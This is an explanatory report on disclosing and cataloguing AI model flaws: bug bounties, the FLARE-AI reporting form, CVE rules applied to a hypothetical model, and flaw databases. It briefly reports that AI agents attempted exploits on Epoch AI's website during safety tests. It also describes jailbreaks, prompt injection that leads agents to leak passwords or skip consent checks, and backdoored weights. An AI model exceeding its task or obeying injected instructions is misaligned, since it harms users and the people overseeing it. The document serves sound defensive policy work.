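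OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted and who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Each company grades findings by criteria it does not disclose. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy has a purpose, since a jailbreak published too early could help someone build a weapon. A ban on disclosure with no end date goes well beyond that purpose, and it does the most harm when several companies share a flaw. A researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company under such an agreement can't be sure of being allowed to warn another company whose model it breaks, let alone that company's integrators.

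Anthropic has also shown that a company can do without these terms. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to the company without signing an agreement, publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It opened this reporting channel after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended, days after launch, over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to that outside pressure. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which could make the grading less arbitrary if other developers adopt it.

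Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence elsewhere, because acknowledging a report creates evidence that the company knew of the danger. They cite legal scholars' warnings and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting liability, but they have no example of a company ignoring a report for this reason.

### Legal protection for finders

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others, calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a central body to pass reports on. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that providers' terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of those terms can deter people from testing at all. HackerOne took part in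 Longpre's paper, and Bugcrowd welcomed the proposed central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center. Both companies run bug bounties and would probably gain business from more disclosure, but that doesn't invalidate the legal concern.

The usual protection is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to pursue researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But the promise may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from the programmes it applies to.

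Someone testing a downloaded model on her own machine isn't using a company's service, so she can't breach its terms of service or lose her account, although the model's licence may still restrict her. But to learn whether an attack she finds also works elsewhere, she has to try it on hosted services whose rules forbid such attempts. This exposes her to legal risk, even though she is the person best placed to discover that the flaw is shared.

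### FLARE-AI: one form, many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the ideas of a standard report and shared distribution into open-source software, released in July 2026. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, of which only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS project had 53. Recipients said they needed to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked. Eight systems had some way of coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

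They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including people at Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta and OpenAI. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI uses an eight-step form that changes according to what the finder enters. It defines a flaw more broadly than Cattell and colleagues do, as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety, security or similar policy. A finder can therefore report a flaw even if the developer's model card is nearly empty.

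The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions follow. The finder then enters contact details, identifies the affected system, and describes the flaw, its effects and the evidence for it. She can also add steps for reproducing it. Once she has named a product, the form shows the company's usage policies so that she can select the one the behaviour breaks. The form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on her answers, and only six are compulsory.

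In the last step she receives a file that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list that FLARE-AI suggests based on her answers. Possible recipients include dozens of AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases of AI flaws. FLARE-AI sends the report by email or through a direct link to the recipient's system, and keeps no central store of reports that an attacker could steal.

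One direct link leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report that arrives this way. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also publish a note like VU#667211 or issue a CVE ID. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, says that someone who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors have it too. CERT/CC can check this and contact the vendors.

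This is clearly better than asking a finder to fill in a dozen forms, but it may not have changed the outcome of VU#667211, where CERT/CC reached seven companies and six sent no statement. Sending a report to many recipients at once also makes a leak more likely. The finder can enter her publication plans on the form, but somebody still has to get the recipients to agree on a date.

Longpre and colleagues have little evidence yet of FLARE-AI's effects. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Those sessions tested whether people could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether people report more flaws and companies deal with them sooner.

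### Who receives a report about open weights

FLARE-AI selects a report's recipients based on the system the finder names. Someone who finds a flaw in a fine-tuned version of Qwen can name that version, and Alibaba too if she knows where it came from, but thousands of other derived models may have inherited the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues leave tracing flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work. Hugging Face, which helped develop FLARE-AI, hosts many of the derived models and could in principle contact the accounts that published them.

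Sometimes the finder knows even less, because she came across the flaw in a finished product and can't tell which model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that product makers either forward such reports to the model's developer or say which models they use and where to report problems with them.

The reporting channels of companies that release open weights vary a good deal.

| Company | What it accepts, or how it responded | Source |
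|---|---|---|
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks and issues with model content | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| Google | Accepts three of four kinds of prompt attack and sends content violations to other channels | Longpre and colleagues, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Pays for weapons-related jailbreaks from accepted researchers, under a non-disclosure agreement | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
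| Microsoft | Accepts AI vulnerabilities and publishes a severity scale for them | Piao and colleagues, August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Answered CERT/CC, but did not regard the jailbreak as an architectural vulnerability | CERT Coordination Center, April 2025 |
| Mistral | Sent CERT/CC no statement | CERT Coordination Center, April 2025 |

A company's channel for reporting flaws in its hosted products may not help with flaws in its open-weight models. For example, OpenAI's recent weapons-related bounty was for GPT-5.5, a hosted model, so it isn't an obvious place to report a flaw in the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b.

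No Chinese developer took part in the FLARE-AI consultation, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge drew mainly on North American and European organisations. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC shows, though, that a report can reach that company. Piao and colleagues report that Huawei's disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. For a flaw in Qwen, Kimi or GLM, a sensible first step is to contact CERT/CC, which accepts reports about any company's system and can approach the developer on the finder's behalf.

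Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would take reports all year, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish their findings and release its own figures on how long each company took. In August 2026 this was still a proposal, and they described FLARE-AI as a first step towards it. AI companies' closest equivalent is an agreement to share information, brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use the agreement.

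When FLARE-AI came out, Carnegie Mellon University wrote that recent US federal initiatives had called for something similar, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The university did not describe one in operation, and it did not say whether one would handle jailbreaks or mainly the ordinary software bugs that AI is now good at finding.

Any clearinghouse would have trouble deciding when to end an embargo on a flaw in open weights. For hosted models, it can wait until each company reports that it has changed its service. But most integrators of open-weight models will not be on the embargo list, so they will first learn of the flaw from the public notice, at the same time as any attacker who reads it.

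## When a flaw in a model gets a CVE number

Companies usually learn about vulnerabilities in their software from scanners rather than from public notices. The scanners identify each installed product and version and look up its CVE IDs. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) that the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists only vulnerabilities that have a CVE ID. Where federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". So if a model's flaw is announced without a CVE ID, the people who could act on the notice may never hear of it.

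### What a CVE ID is and who assigns it

A CVE ID, such as CVE-2026-41523, is a shared name for a vulnerability. It belongs to a short public record, which must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the problem and link to a public source. The record doesn't indicate what a company should repair first, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July.

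Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign CVE IDs. They include software companies, open-source projects, national response teams and security researchers. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, is a CNA. Each CNA works within a published scope, and the one with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. That CNA is often the company that makes the product, so the company is the first to judge whether its own product has a vulnerability.

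The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August. In the rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a choice left to the CNA. Most of the rules that matter for AI models are recommendations, so two CNAs can follow them and still disagree.

The definition of a vulnerability has two halves, joined by a semicolon. The first requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that an attacker can read something secret, alter something without permission, or stop something from working. The second is CERT/CC's broader wording, which covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy. It isn't clear whether the second half adds to the first or only restates it. This makes no difference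 for a bug in an image library, which meets both halves, but a jailbreak may meet only the second.

### Three flaws in one model

A developer releases a hypothetical open-weight model, Larch, along with a small library for loading it. One company sells banks a Larch-based assistant that answers their customers' questions. Another sells a Larch-based coding agent that reads web pages and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Hobbyists publish smaller, quantised copies of Larch on a hub.

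#### The loader bug

A researcher finds that a malformed configuration file makes the loading library run an attacker's code. This is a vulnerability under any reading of the definition. The bank assistant and the coding agent both contain the library, but under rule 4.2.13 a CNA must not assign separate IDs to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code. The bug gets one ID, which both companies cite in their own advisories. Red Hat, for example, tracked the vLLM bug under vLLM's ID.

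If the coding agent's maker is a CNA and finds the bug first, it should try to tell the library's maintainers. If the maintainers are also a CNA, it must tell them and give them the first chance to assign the ID. If another team writes its own loader and makes the same mistake, that loader should get a separate ID because the two loaders don't share code.

#### The backdoor

Someone might also plant a backdoor in a copy of Larch and upload it under a similar name. Rule 4.1.8 lets a CNA treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability but doesn't require it to. A tampered copy that passes for the real Larch fits this rule fairly well. Rule 4.1.7 forbids CVE IDs for general-purpose malicious code, such as ordinary viruses. A model that an attacker fine-tunes to be malicious and publishes under a new name is harder to classify, since it is both a modified product and something its maker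 always meant to be harmful.

The product's maker normally gets the first chance to assign an ID, but here the maker is the attacker. A research CNA would have to do it instead, or one of the program's CNAs of last resort, which handle cases nobody else covers. The record would name the tampered repository rather than Larch, and the remedy would be to go back to the original file. CNAs must not assign IDs to vulnerabilities built deliberately for teaching or research, so a backdoor that researchers plant in their own test copy doesn't qualify.

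If a hobbyist unknowingly quantises the tampered copy, the number of IDs depends on whether the two files share "vulnerable code", and the rules don't settle whether weights are code. A CNA that is unsure whether products share code should assign separate IDs, but a CNA that is unsure whether two problems can be fixed independently should assign only one. A CNA could reasonably have both doubts here, which would lead to opposite results.

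#### The jailbreak

The last flaw is a string of text that gets Larch to drop its refusals on almost any request. The bank assistant's maker has given the model access to every account, so a customer can use the string to read someone else's balance. This is a loss of confidentiality, so it clearly meets the definition.

A man running Larch at home uses the same string to get instructions for making a poison. He has not reached any data or system he wasn't entitled to use. Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. He has bypassed the developer's policy against such answers, and a CNA might treat that policy as a security policy, though many people would call it a safety policy and not count the bypass as a vulnerability.

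Rule 4.1.6, which the CVE Program reworded in August 2026, is a bigger obstacle. Under it, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or hindering attacks should not normally count as a vulnerability. An antivirus program that misses a new virus isn't vulnerable in this sense, because nobody expects it to catch every virus. A filter in front of Larch is also an imperfect detector. Safety training probably is too, since it teaches the model to recognise harmful requests and everyone knows it will miss some.

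The rule has exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in one implementation of it, but gives no threshold for either. FAR.AI's low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always worked, so a finder could reasonably argue that training that fails that often is fundamentally ineffective. The developer could answer that the same training stopped every direct request.

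Several rules favour assigning an ID. Rule 4.2.3 bars a CNA from refusing solely because the product is AI, and under rule 4.2.7 it should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. These two rules only exclude bad reasons for refusing, but rule 4.2.2.2 recommends publication and an ID when people other than the product's maker need to act or assess their risk. This argument is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, whose makers can act alone. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign the ID, so that people can refer to the problem while they debate it.

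Under these rules, the jailbreak of the bank assistant should get a CVE ID. The jailbreak at home probably shouldn't, but if the CNA is undecided, it should get one too.

A record for the jailbreak would also be awkward to keep up to date. CVE records should list fixed versions. If the developer retrains Larch and the string's success rate falls from 90% to 10%, calling the new version fixed would mislead integrators, and calling it affected would hide most of the improvement. A CNA may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old ID. With a jailbreak, it might have to make that choice after every round of retraining.

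### One ID or many

If a CNA accepts that the jailbreak is a vulnerability, it then has to decide what the ID should name. The most important rule for this decision is 4.2.14, which applies when one product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality of another, as the bank assistant uses Larch.

- If there is a secure way to use the component, each known vulnerable implementation must get its own ID.
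- If there is no secure way, there must be a single ID.
- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate IDs to the known vulnerable implementations.

The bank assistant's maker could have used Larch securely by having its software look up only the logged-in customer's account and pass nothing else to the model. The string would still work on Larch, but it couldn't reveal another customer's balance. So the assistant gets its own CVE ID, and so does any other product that someone shows to have the same fault. The banks' scanners flag the assistant, and the banks ask its maker for an update. Larch doesn't appear as a vulnerable product, and its developer can say that the assistant's maker gave the model too much access.

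The coding agent is a harder case because its job is to read web pages written by strangers and act on them. If a page containing the string can make the agent send out the programmer's passwords, the agent's maker can require approval for each command or keep passwords away from the model. Someone who thinks those measures are enough will say that Larch can be used securely and give the agent its own ID. Others may think that programmers approve commands without reading them, or that an agent with no access to anything is useless. They will say there is no secure way to use Larch and give it a single ID, which covers the agent and every other product built on the model.

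Spring and colleagues write that when every implementation of a communication protocol such as Bluetooth is vulnerable, a single ID for the protocol makes it clear that its designer or standards body is responsible for the repair. A single ID for Larch would similarly show that the developer is responsible. The integrators could tell their customers that the problem lies upstream and that they are waiting for new weights.

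But they might wait a long time, and their customers may not accept the excuse. Spring and colleagues note that many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE ID. A bank with such a policy would have an overdue fix that neither it nor the integrator could complete by installing an update, because the developer can make a jailbreak succeed less often but can't promise to remove the weakness. The integrator would probably end up adding filters and limiting access anyway. The CNA rules don't require anyone to fix a vulnerability, and the single ID affects who appears responsible much more than who does the work.

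The answer also depends on which security policy the attacker is breaking. If the policy is that no customer sees another's balance, an application can enforce it without trusting the model, so there is a secure way to use Larch. If the policy is that Larch must never explain how to make a poison, no application can enforce it against someone who has the weights at home, and rule 4.2.14 would lead to a single ID for Larch. But whether there is a vulnerability at all is least clear in this case. The rules therefore tend to lead to IDs for integrators' products, where the harm is easy to describe in security terms, and seldom for the model.

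The instruction for uncertain cases has the same effect, because it tells CNAs to assign separate IDs to "known" vulnerable implementations, and someone has to test a product before it is known to be vulnerable. If a finder tests the bank assistant and the coding agent, those two get IDs, and the thousands of other products built on Larch get none. Many integrators also use a model only in internal systems, and CNAs should not assign IDs to products that were never publicly available. These integrators would see the jailbreak in their scanners only if Larch itself had an ID.

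CNAs have already recorded prompt-related flaws under the names of products that integrate a model. CVE-2024-3303, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and the record lists three ranges of affected GitLab versions. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a newer case, CVE-2026-78379, from August 2026. It concerns a package of tools that Amazon publishes for AI agents. One tool runs Python code and is meant to ask a person for consent first, but a crafted prompt could cause another tool to call it with a setting that skipped this step. Version 0.8.5 of the package fixed the flaw. An agent's model may be just as easy to mislead after the update, but both products could be built securely, and the companies that built them could repair them.

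If Larch did get a single ID, an integrator whose product was safe would need a way to say so. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January describe a pilot that lets companies downstream of a vulnerable component attach their own product's status to the component's record. The bank assistant's maker could add that its product contains Larch but never gives it other customers' data. The program planned a demonstration version for February and expected to move to live records in early March at the earliest. This would help companies that sell products, but it wouldn't do much for the anonymous user who published a quantised copy and has since lost interest in it.

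| Flaw in Larch | Does it count as a vulnerability? | IDs | Who appears to have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader bug | Yes | One, shared by every product that contains the library | The library's maintainers, then everyone who uses it |
| Backdoor in a tampered copy | It may | One for the tampered copy; unclear for copies derived from it | Whoever installed the copy |
| Jailbreak, where secure use is possible | Yes, if it exposes data or lets an attacker act | One for each product known to be vulnerable | Each integrator |
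| Jailbreak, where secure use is impossible | Disputed | One, for the model | The developer |

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE IDs. NVIDIA develops much of the software that runs models and also releases its own models, so it has an interest in both sides of this question. It sorts the flaws for which people propose model CVEs into bugs in the surrounding software, supply-chain tampering, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data or following hostile prompts. The bugs already get IDs under the software's name. NVIDIA would handle most tampering by checking where files come from, and would leave statistical behaviour to application designers.

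Its main analogy is SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field such as a website's search box. The database runs the command as designed. The fault is in the website, which passed a stranger's text to the database unchecked, so the website gets the CVE ID. In NVIDIA's view, a jailbroken model is likewise doing inference as designed, and the application has failed to control who can query the model or to detect hostile queries.

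NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a model should get a CVE ID by asking whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an ID would help users find and repair it. It expects both answers to be no in almost every case. The exception is a model deliberately backdoored by poisoning its training data, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain checks to an ID.

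For Larch's loader bug and its backdoor, this gives much the same result as the CNA rules. The disagreement is over the jailbreak, where the SQL analogy holds only if a secure method exists, a condition NVIDIA doesn't state. A programmer can send a database the command and the stranger's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Because this method exists, rule 4.2.14 assigns the ID to each website that doesn't use it. A language model gets its instructions and the stranger's text in one stream, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop it from following instructions in that text. The analogy works for the bank assistant, which can keep other customers' data away from the model, but less well for the coding agent, which has to give the model both the stranger's text and the power to act.

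NVIDIA's second question doesn't match the rules either. A problem that affects everything of its kind can still get an ID, and rule 4.2.14 exists partly to give such cases a single one. The rules cite CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, an algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files. MD5 became insecure as computers got faster. The rules also don't require a weakness to be fixable, although NVIDIA writes that CVEs track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". And some jailbreaks would pass NVIDIA's test of being particular to one model. An attacker can tune a string to Larch's weights, and in *SoK*'s tests even the attack that transferred best failed on other models more than half the time.

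NVIDIA has a stronger argument when it says that IDs for models would be of little use. In 2020, Spring and colleagues, most of whom worked at or near CERT/CC, considered what would happen if CNAs assigned such IDs, starting with algorithms. CERT/CC had warned in a notice, VU#425163, that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can be made to misclassify almost anything. Spring and colleagues applied the CNA rules of the time and found that the notice qualified for an ID. It needed exactly one under the older equivalent of 4.2.14, because there was no known secure way to train a model by gradient descent. The rules they applied had no exclusion like 4.1.6.

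Several of CERT/CC's own analysts were unconvinced. They argued that nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could take charge of a fix; that some systems using it never receive input from an attacker; and that the only known remedy was to put several layers of defence around the model. They thought the problem belonged in a list of general weaknesses, such as MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, rather than among vulnerabilities in specific products. Spring and colleagues did not resolve the disagreement, and said that either the rules or the analysts' intuitions might have to change.

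Spring and colleagues then tried assigning IDs to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern, designed by another team, that hid its wearer from two well-known systems for detecting people in images. They had little doubt that a trained model is a product, since it has a version and can stay in use for years. They also found an ID more useful here than for an algorithm, because the advice could be specific. Someone guarding a building could switch to infrared cameras, since it is harder to make clothing with a misleading heat pattern.

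But every trained model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new model would have been released with open CVE IDs. Most of these vulnerabilities would have scored above 9 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, which assumes a reasonable worst case, so the scores wouldn't have helped anyone choose what to fix. Researchers might also have stopped sharing models if they saw an ID as a criticism of their work. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred such IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019. With millions of public models on Hugging Face, that estimate looks far too low, unless CNAs assign IDs only to models that many people use.

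They also mention a case that may already have crossed NVIDIA's line. CVE-2019-8760 identifies a vulnerability in Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones by recognising the owner's face, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The CVE names Apple's product, but Apple repaired the model. This was easier to accept because Face ID, unlike most language models, has a definite job. It exists to keep strangers out, so nobody disputes that security has failed when it recognises the wrong face.

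### What happens to a jailbreak in practice

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Its CVE assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and directs reports of them to separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that require users to act, but generally not to problems on its own servers. A company that installs OpenAI's coding agent can therefore expect an ID when the agent has a serious bug.

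By that reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight models need CVE IDs more than its other products do, because only the people who downloaded GPT-OSS-20b can replace their copies. But the exclusion also covers these models, since it doesn't distinguish between a model on OpenAI's servers and one on a customer's.

A developer's refusal doesn't have to be final. Once a vulnerability is public, a CNA loses its right of first refusal if it has announced in advance that it won't assign an ID, or if it declines or fails to answer within 72 hours. A Root, one of the program's supervising organisations, must then decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to assign the ID. So if someone published a jailbreak of GPT-OSS-20b and asked for an ID, a Root would have to consider the request, though it could still reject it under rule 4.1.6. If the flaw isn't public yet, the finder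 has to go through the program's dispute process when OpenAI decides that there is no vulnerability, but can ask a CNA of last resort for an ID when OpenAI accepts that there is one and chooses not to assign an ID.

The CVE Program's board discussed a dispute of this kind in January 2026, without naming the companies or saying whether the product involved AI. A vendor had decided that a reported problem wasn't a vulnerability. The CNA acting for the researcher escalated the dispute to a Root and eventually published the record itself. Board members added that the 72-hour limit for assigning an ID is meant to start only after someone has determined that there is a vulnerability, so it does little to help a finder whose dispute is about that determination.

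The August 2026 rules also added a condition for a CNA to keep its right of first refusal. It must offer some way to request an ID without terms that interfere with assigning the ID and publishing the record. A company whose CVE policy covered jailbreaks would have trouble meeting this condition if it heard about them only from researchers bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

### The playbook that hasn't appeared

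The CVE Program has tried to give CNAs clearer guidance. Its AI working group grew out of a few informal meetings in 2024. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August list the group's initial questions. Ordinary bugs in AI tools seemed straightforward, but the group was less sure whether poor output is a vulnerability, whether it is one when a company uses a medical model for business questions, and how to record versions of a service that changes every day. That December a CVE board member called the matter urgent because other organisations might define the scope if the program didn't.

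According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, the group concluded early on that a prompt injection generally shouldn't get an ID if it merely gets past detection, but can if it leads to a familiar kind of security failure, such as exposing personal data. This matches the difference between Larch at home and Larch in the bank assistant. Keller works for a security vendor and is describing the group's views second-hand, but the current wording of rule 4.1.6 is consistent with his account.

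The group then started writing a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program (2025) scheduled a review of the first draft for May 2025, and the group presented a draft to the board on 1 October. The draft covered unsafe model loading and prompt injection, among other topics. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group's view was that most problems arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

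The CVE Program does not appear to have published it in the fourteen months since. None of the changes listed for the August 2026 rules is specific to AI. The program's public work on AI this year has mostly concerned a different problem, the large number of ordinary software bugs that AI systems now find. The July forum was about these bugs, and so is the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let leading AI companies assign IDs to vulnerabilities they discover in other people's products. A CNA that receives a jailbreak report still has only the general rules and its own judgement to work with.

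### How many AI flaws have IDs

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), a study presented at the AISec workshop, gives some idea of how CNAs have used that judgement. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents, in which one proposes a classification and another criticises it, and ran it over about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, as a conventional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or as "adversarial AI", meaning an attack on the AI itself. It then matched the adversarial records to an attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute.

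About 1.57% of the records, or some 2,000, concerned AI. Conventional supply-chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), and adversarial AI made up 0.52% (about 670). CNAs have been publishing more adversarial AI records since 2024, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy barely appear.

The smaller figure could be too high, because almost all the records are unrelated and even a low error rate among them would add many false matches. If the system had wrongly put one in 200 of the unrelated records into the adversarial group, those errors would account for about 630 of the 670. The count could also be too low, since CVE descriptions are often brief. Maugeri recommends that future work also draw on full advisories.

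The size of the adversarial group also doesn't show how many models have CVE IDs. The GitLab case involves an attack on a language model, but the ID is listed under GitLab, and an integrator running the same model in another product would find nothing under the model's name.

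## Databases of AI flaws and the problem of naming affected models

An integrator that runs a downloaded model needs to check a database for known flaws that affect it and get a result that a program can act on. This usually works for ordinary software. For example, a scanner that finds an old copy of vLLM reports CVE-2026-41523 and the version that fixes it. For the scanner to do this, the database record needs a product name that it recognises, the range of affected versions and the first repaired version.

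Even for software, these records became less complete in 2026. NIST, which runs the NVD, used to try to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE record, which it calls enrichment. Since 15 April it has given priority to vulnerabilities that are in the US government's catalogue of those already exploited, or that affect software used by federal agencies or defined as critical by a 2021 executive order (SecurityWeek, 2026). NIST (2026) explained that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it fell behind even though it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

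The NVD still lists every CVE, but NIST marks the rest "lowest priority" and has no schedule for enriching them. It treated most of its older backlog the same way, though anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), the NVD recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July, more than NIST has enriched in any full year. A scanner can still use the product details that the CNA supplied, but if those are vague, it may miss a bug in an obscure model loader even though the bug has a CVE ID.

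Flaws in models themselves seldom have CVE IDs, so an integrator has to look for them in more specialised catalogues.

### Catalogues of single flaws

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID. AVID's *Database* separates reports, which describe one occurrence, from vulnerabilities, which describe a recurring failure. It sorts reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "issue" is based on a handful of samples, an "advisory" on a qualitative judgement of several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold. None of these grades requires anyone to have repeated the reporter's work.

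AVID relaunched in 2026 with 277 new reports. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, these came from published CVEs, automated tests of models, and failures submitted by security companies and others. AVID's 2026 report numbers have since passed 1,700. But AVID has stopped adding vulnerability records because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. A record of a recurring failure in a named model would be more useful to an integrator than many reports of single occurrences.

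AVID's first 58 reports for 2026 are CVEs in software. The next 66 are jailbreaks and prompt injections, and 52 of them have "Multiple Model" in the title, where an integrator would look for a model's name. A long series of reports then covers tests of one open-weight model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with garak, a program that sends a model batches of hostile prompts. These reports are much more useful because they identify a dated release and the exact test, so anyone with a copy of the model can repeat it. They come close to AVID's aim of providing reproducible details "down to specific models and datasets".

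Many of the imported software records are hard for a program to use. One AVID (2026) record covers a bug in a tool for publishing Python packages, included because AI developers use such tools, although the bug is "not AI-specific". The vulnerable versions, 1.13.2 to 1.13.5, and the repaired version, 1.13.6, appear only in prose, and the field for the affected product contains only the word "publish". In AVID's record of a flaw in doccano, a tool for labelling training data, the developer, deployer and product name are all "n/a". A person can understand either record, but searching those fields for doccano would miss its flaw. The documentation for VulnCheck's *AI Vulnerability Database* (2025) shows that a commercial vulnerability feed has carried AVID's records since December 2025, so security tools can already fetch them.

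Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, runs the other large catalogue of single flaws. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which would give it control of a catalogue of flaws in its own models and its competitors'. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* had 985 findings and 1,119 evaluated models when staff last updated the analysis, on 9 September 2026. Each finding summarises a piece of published research, and a person approves it before it appears, but nobody repeats the experiments. Promptfoo's *Research Data API*, the documentation for programs that query the database, describes a filter for independently verified findings, but the database has none.

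### Catalogues of incidents and of weakness types

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects incidents, which it defines as alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system is implicated. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that a risk that hasn't materialised doesn't qualify. The database therefore excludes a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone.

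Editors of the AI Incident Database write each entry from reports by other people, often journalists, and judge the evidence without trying to reproduce the event. Their guide has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the systems involved. The database held just over 750 incidents when its editors published *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. Part of the growth comes from adding older events, and Atherton (2026) reports that the 148 numbers added between May and July include many of them.

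In Incident 1828, listed on the AI Incident Database home page, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another company's safety tests. Epoch did not name the models because it hadn't independently verified which ones were involved. That was sensible, but it means an integrator can't tell whether it runs one of them.

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, lists types of mistake. CWE-1427, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE last revised it in April 2026. The entry has fields for when in development the mistake occurs, its consequences, ways to detect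 and reduce it, and known examples. All four examples are applications or libraries that use a model. MITRE adds that jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry.

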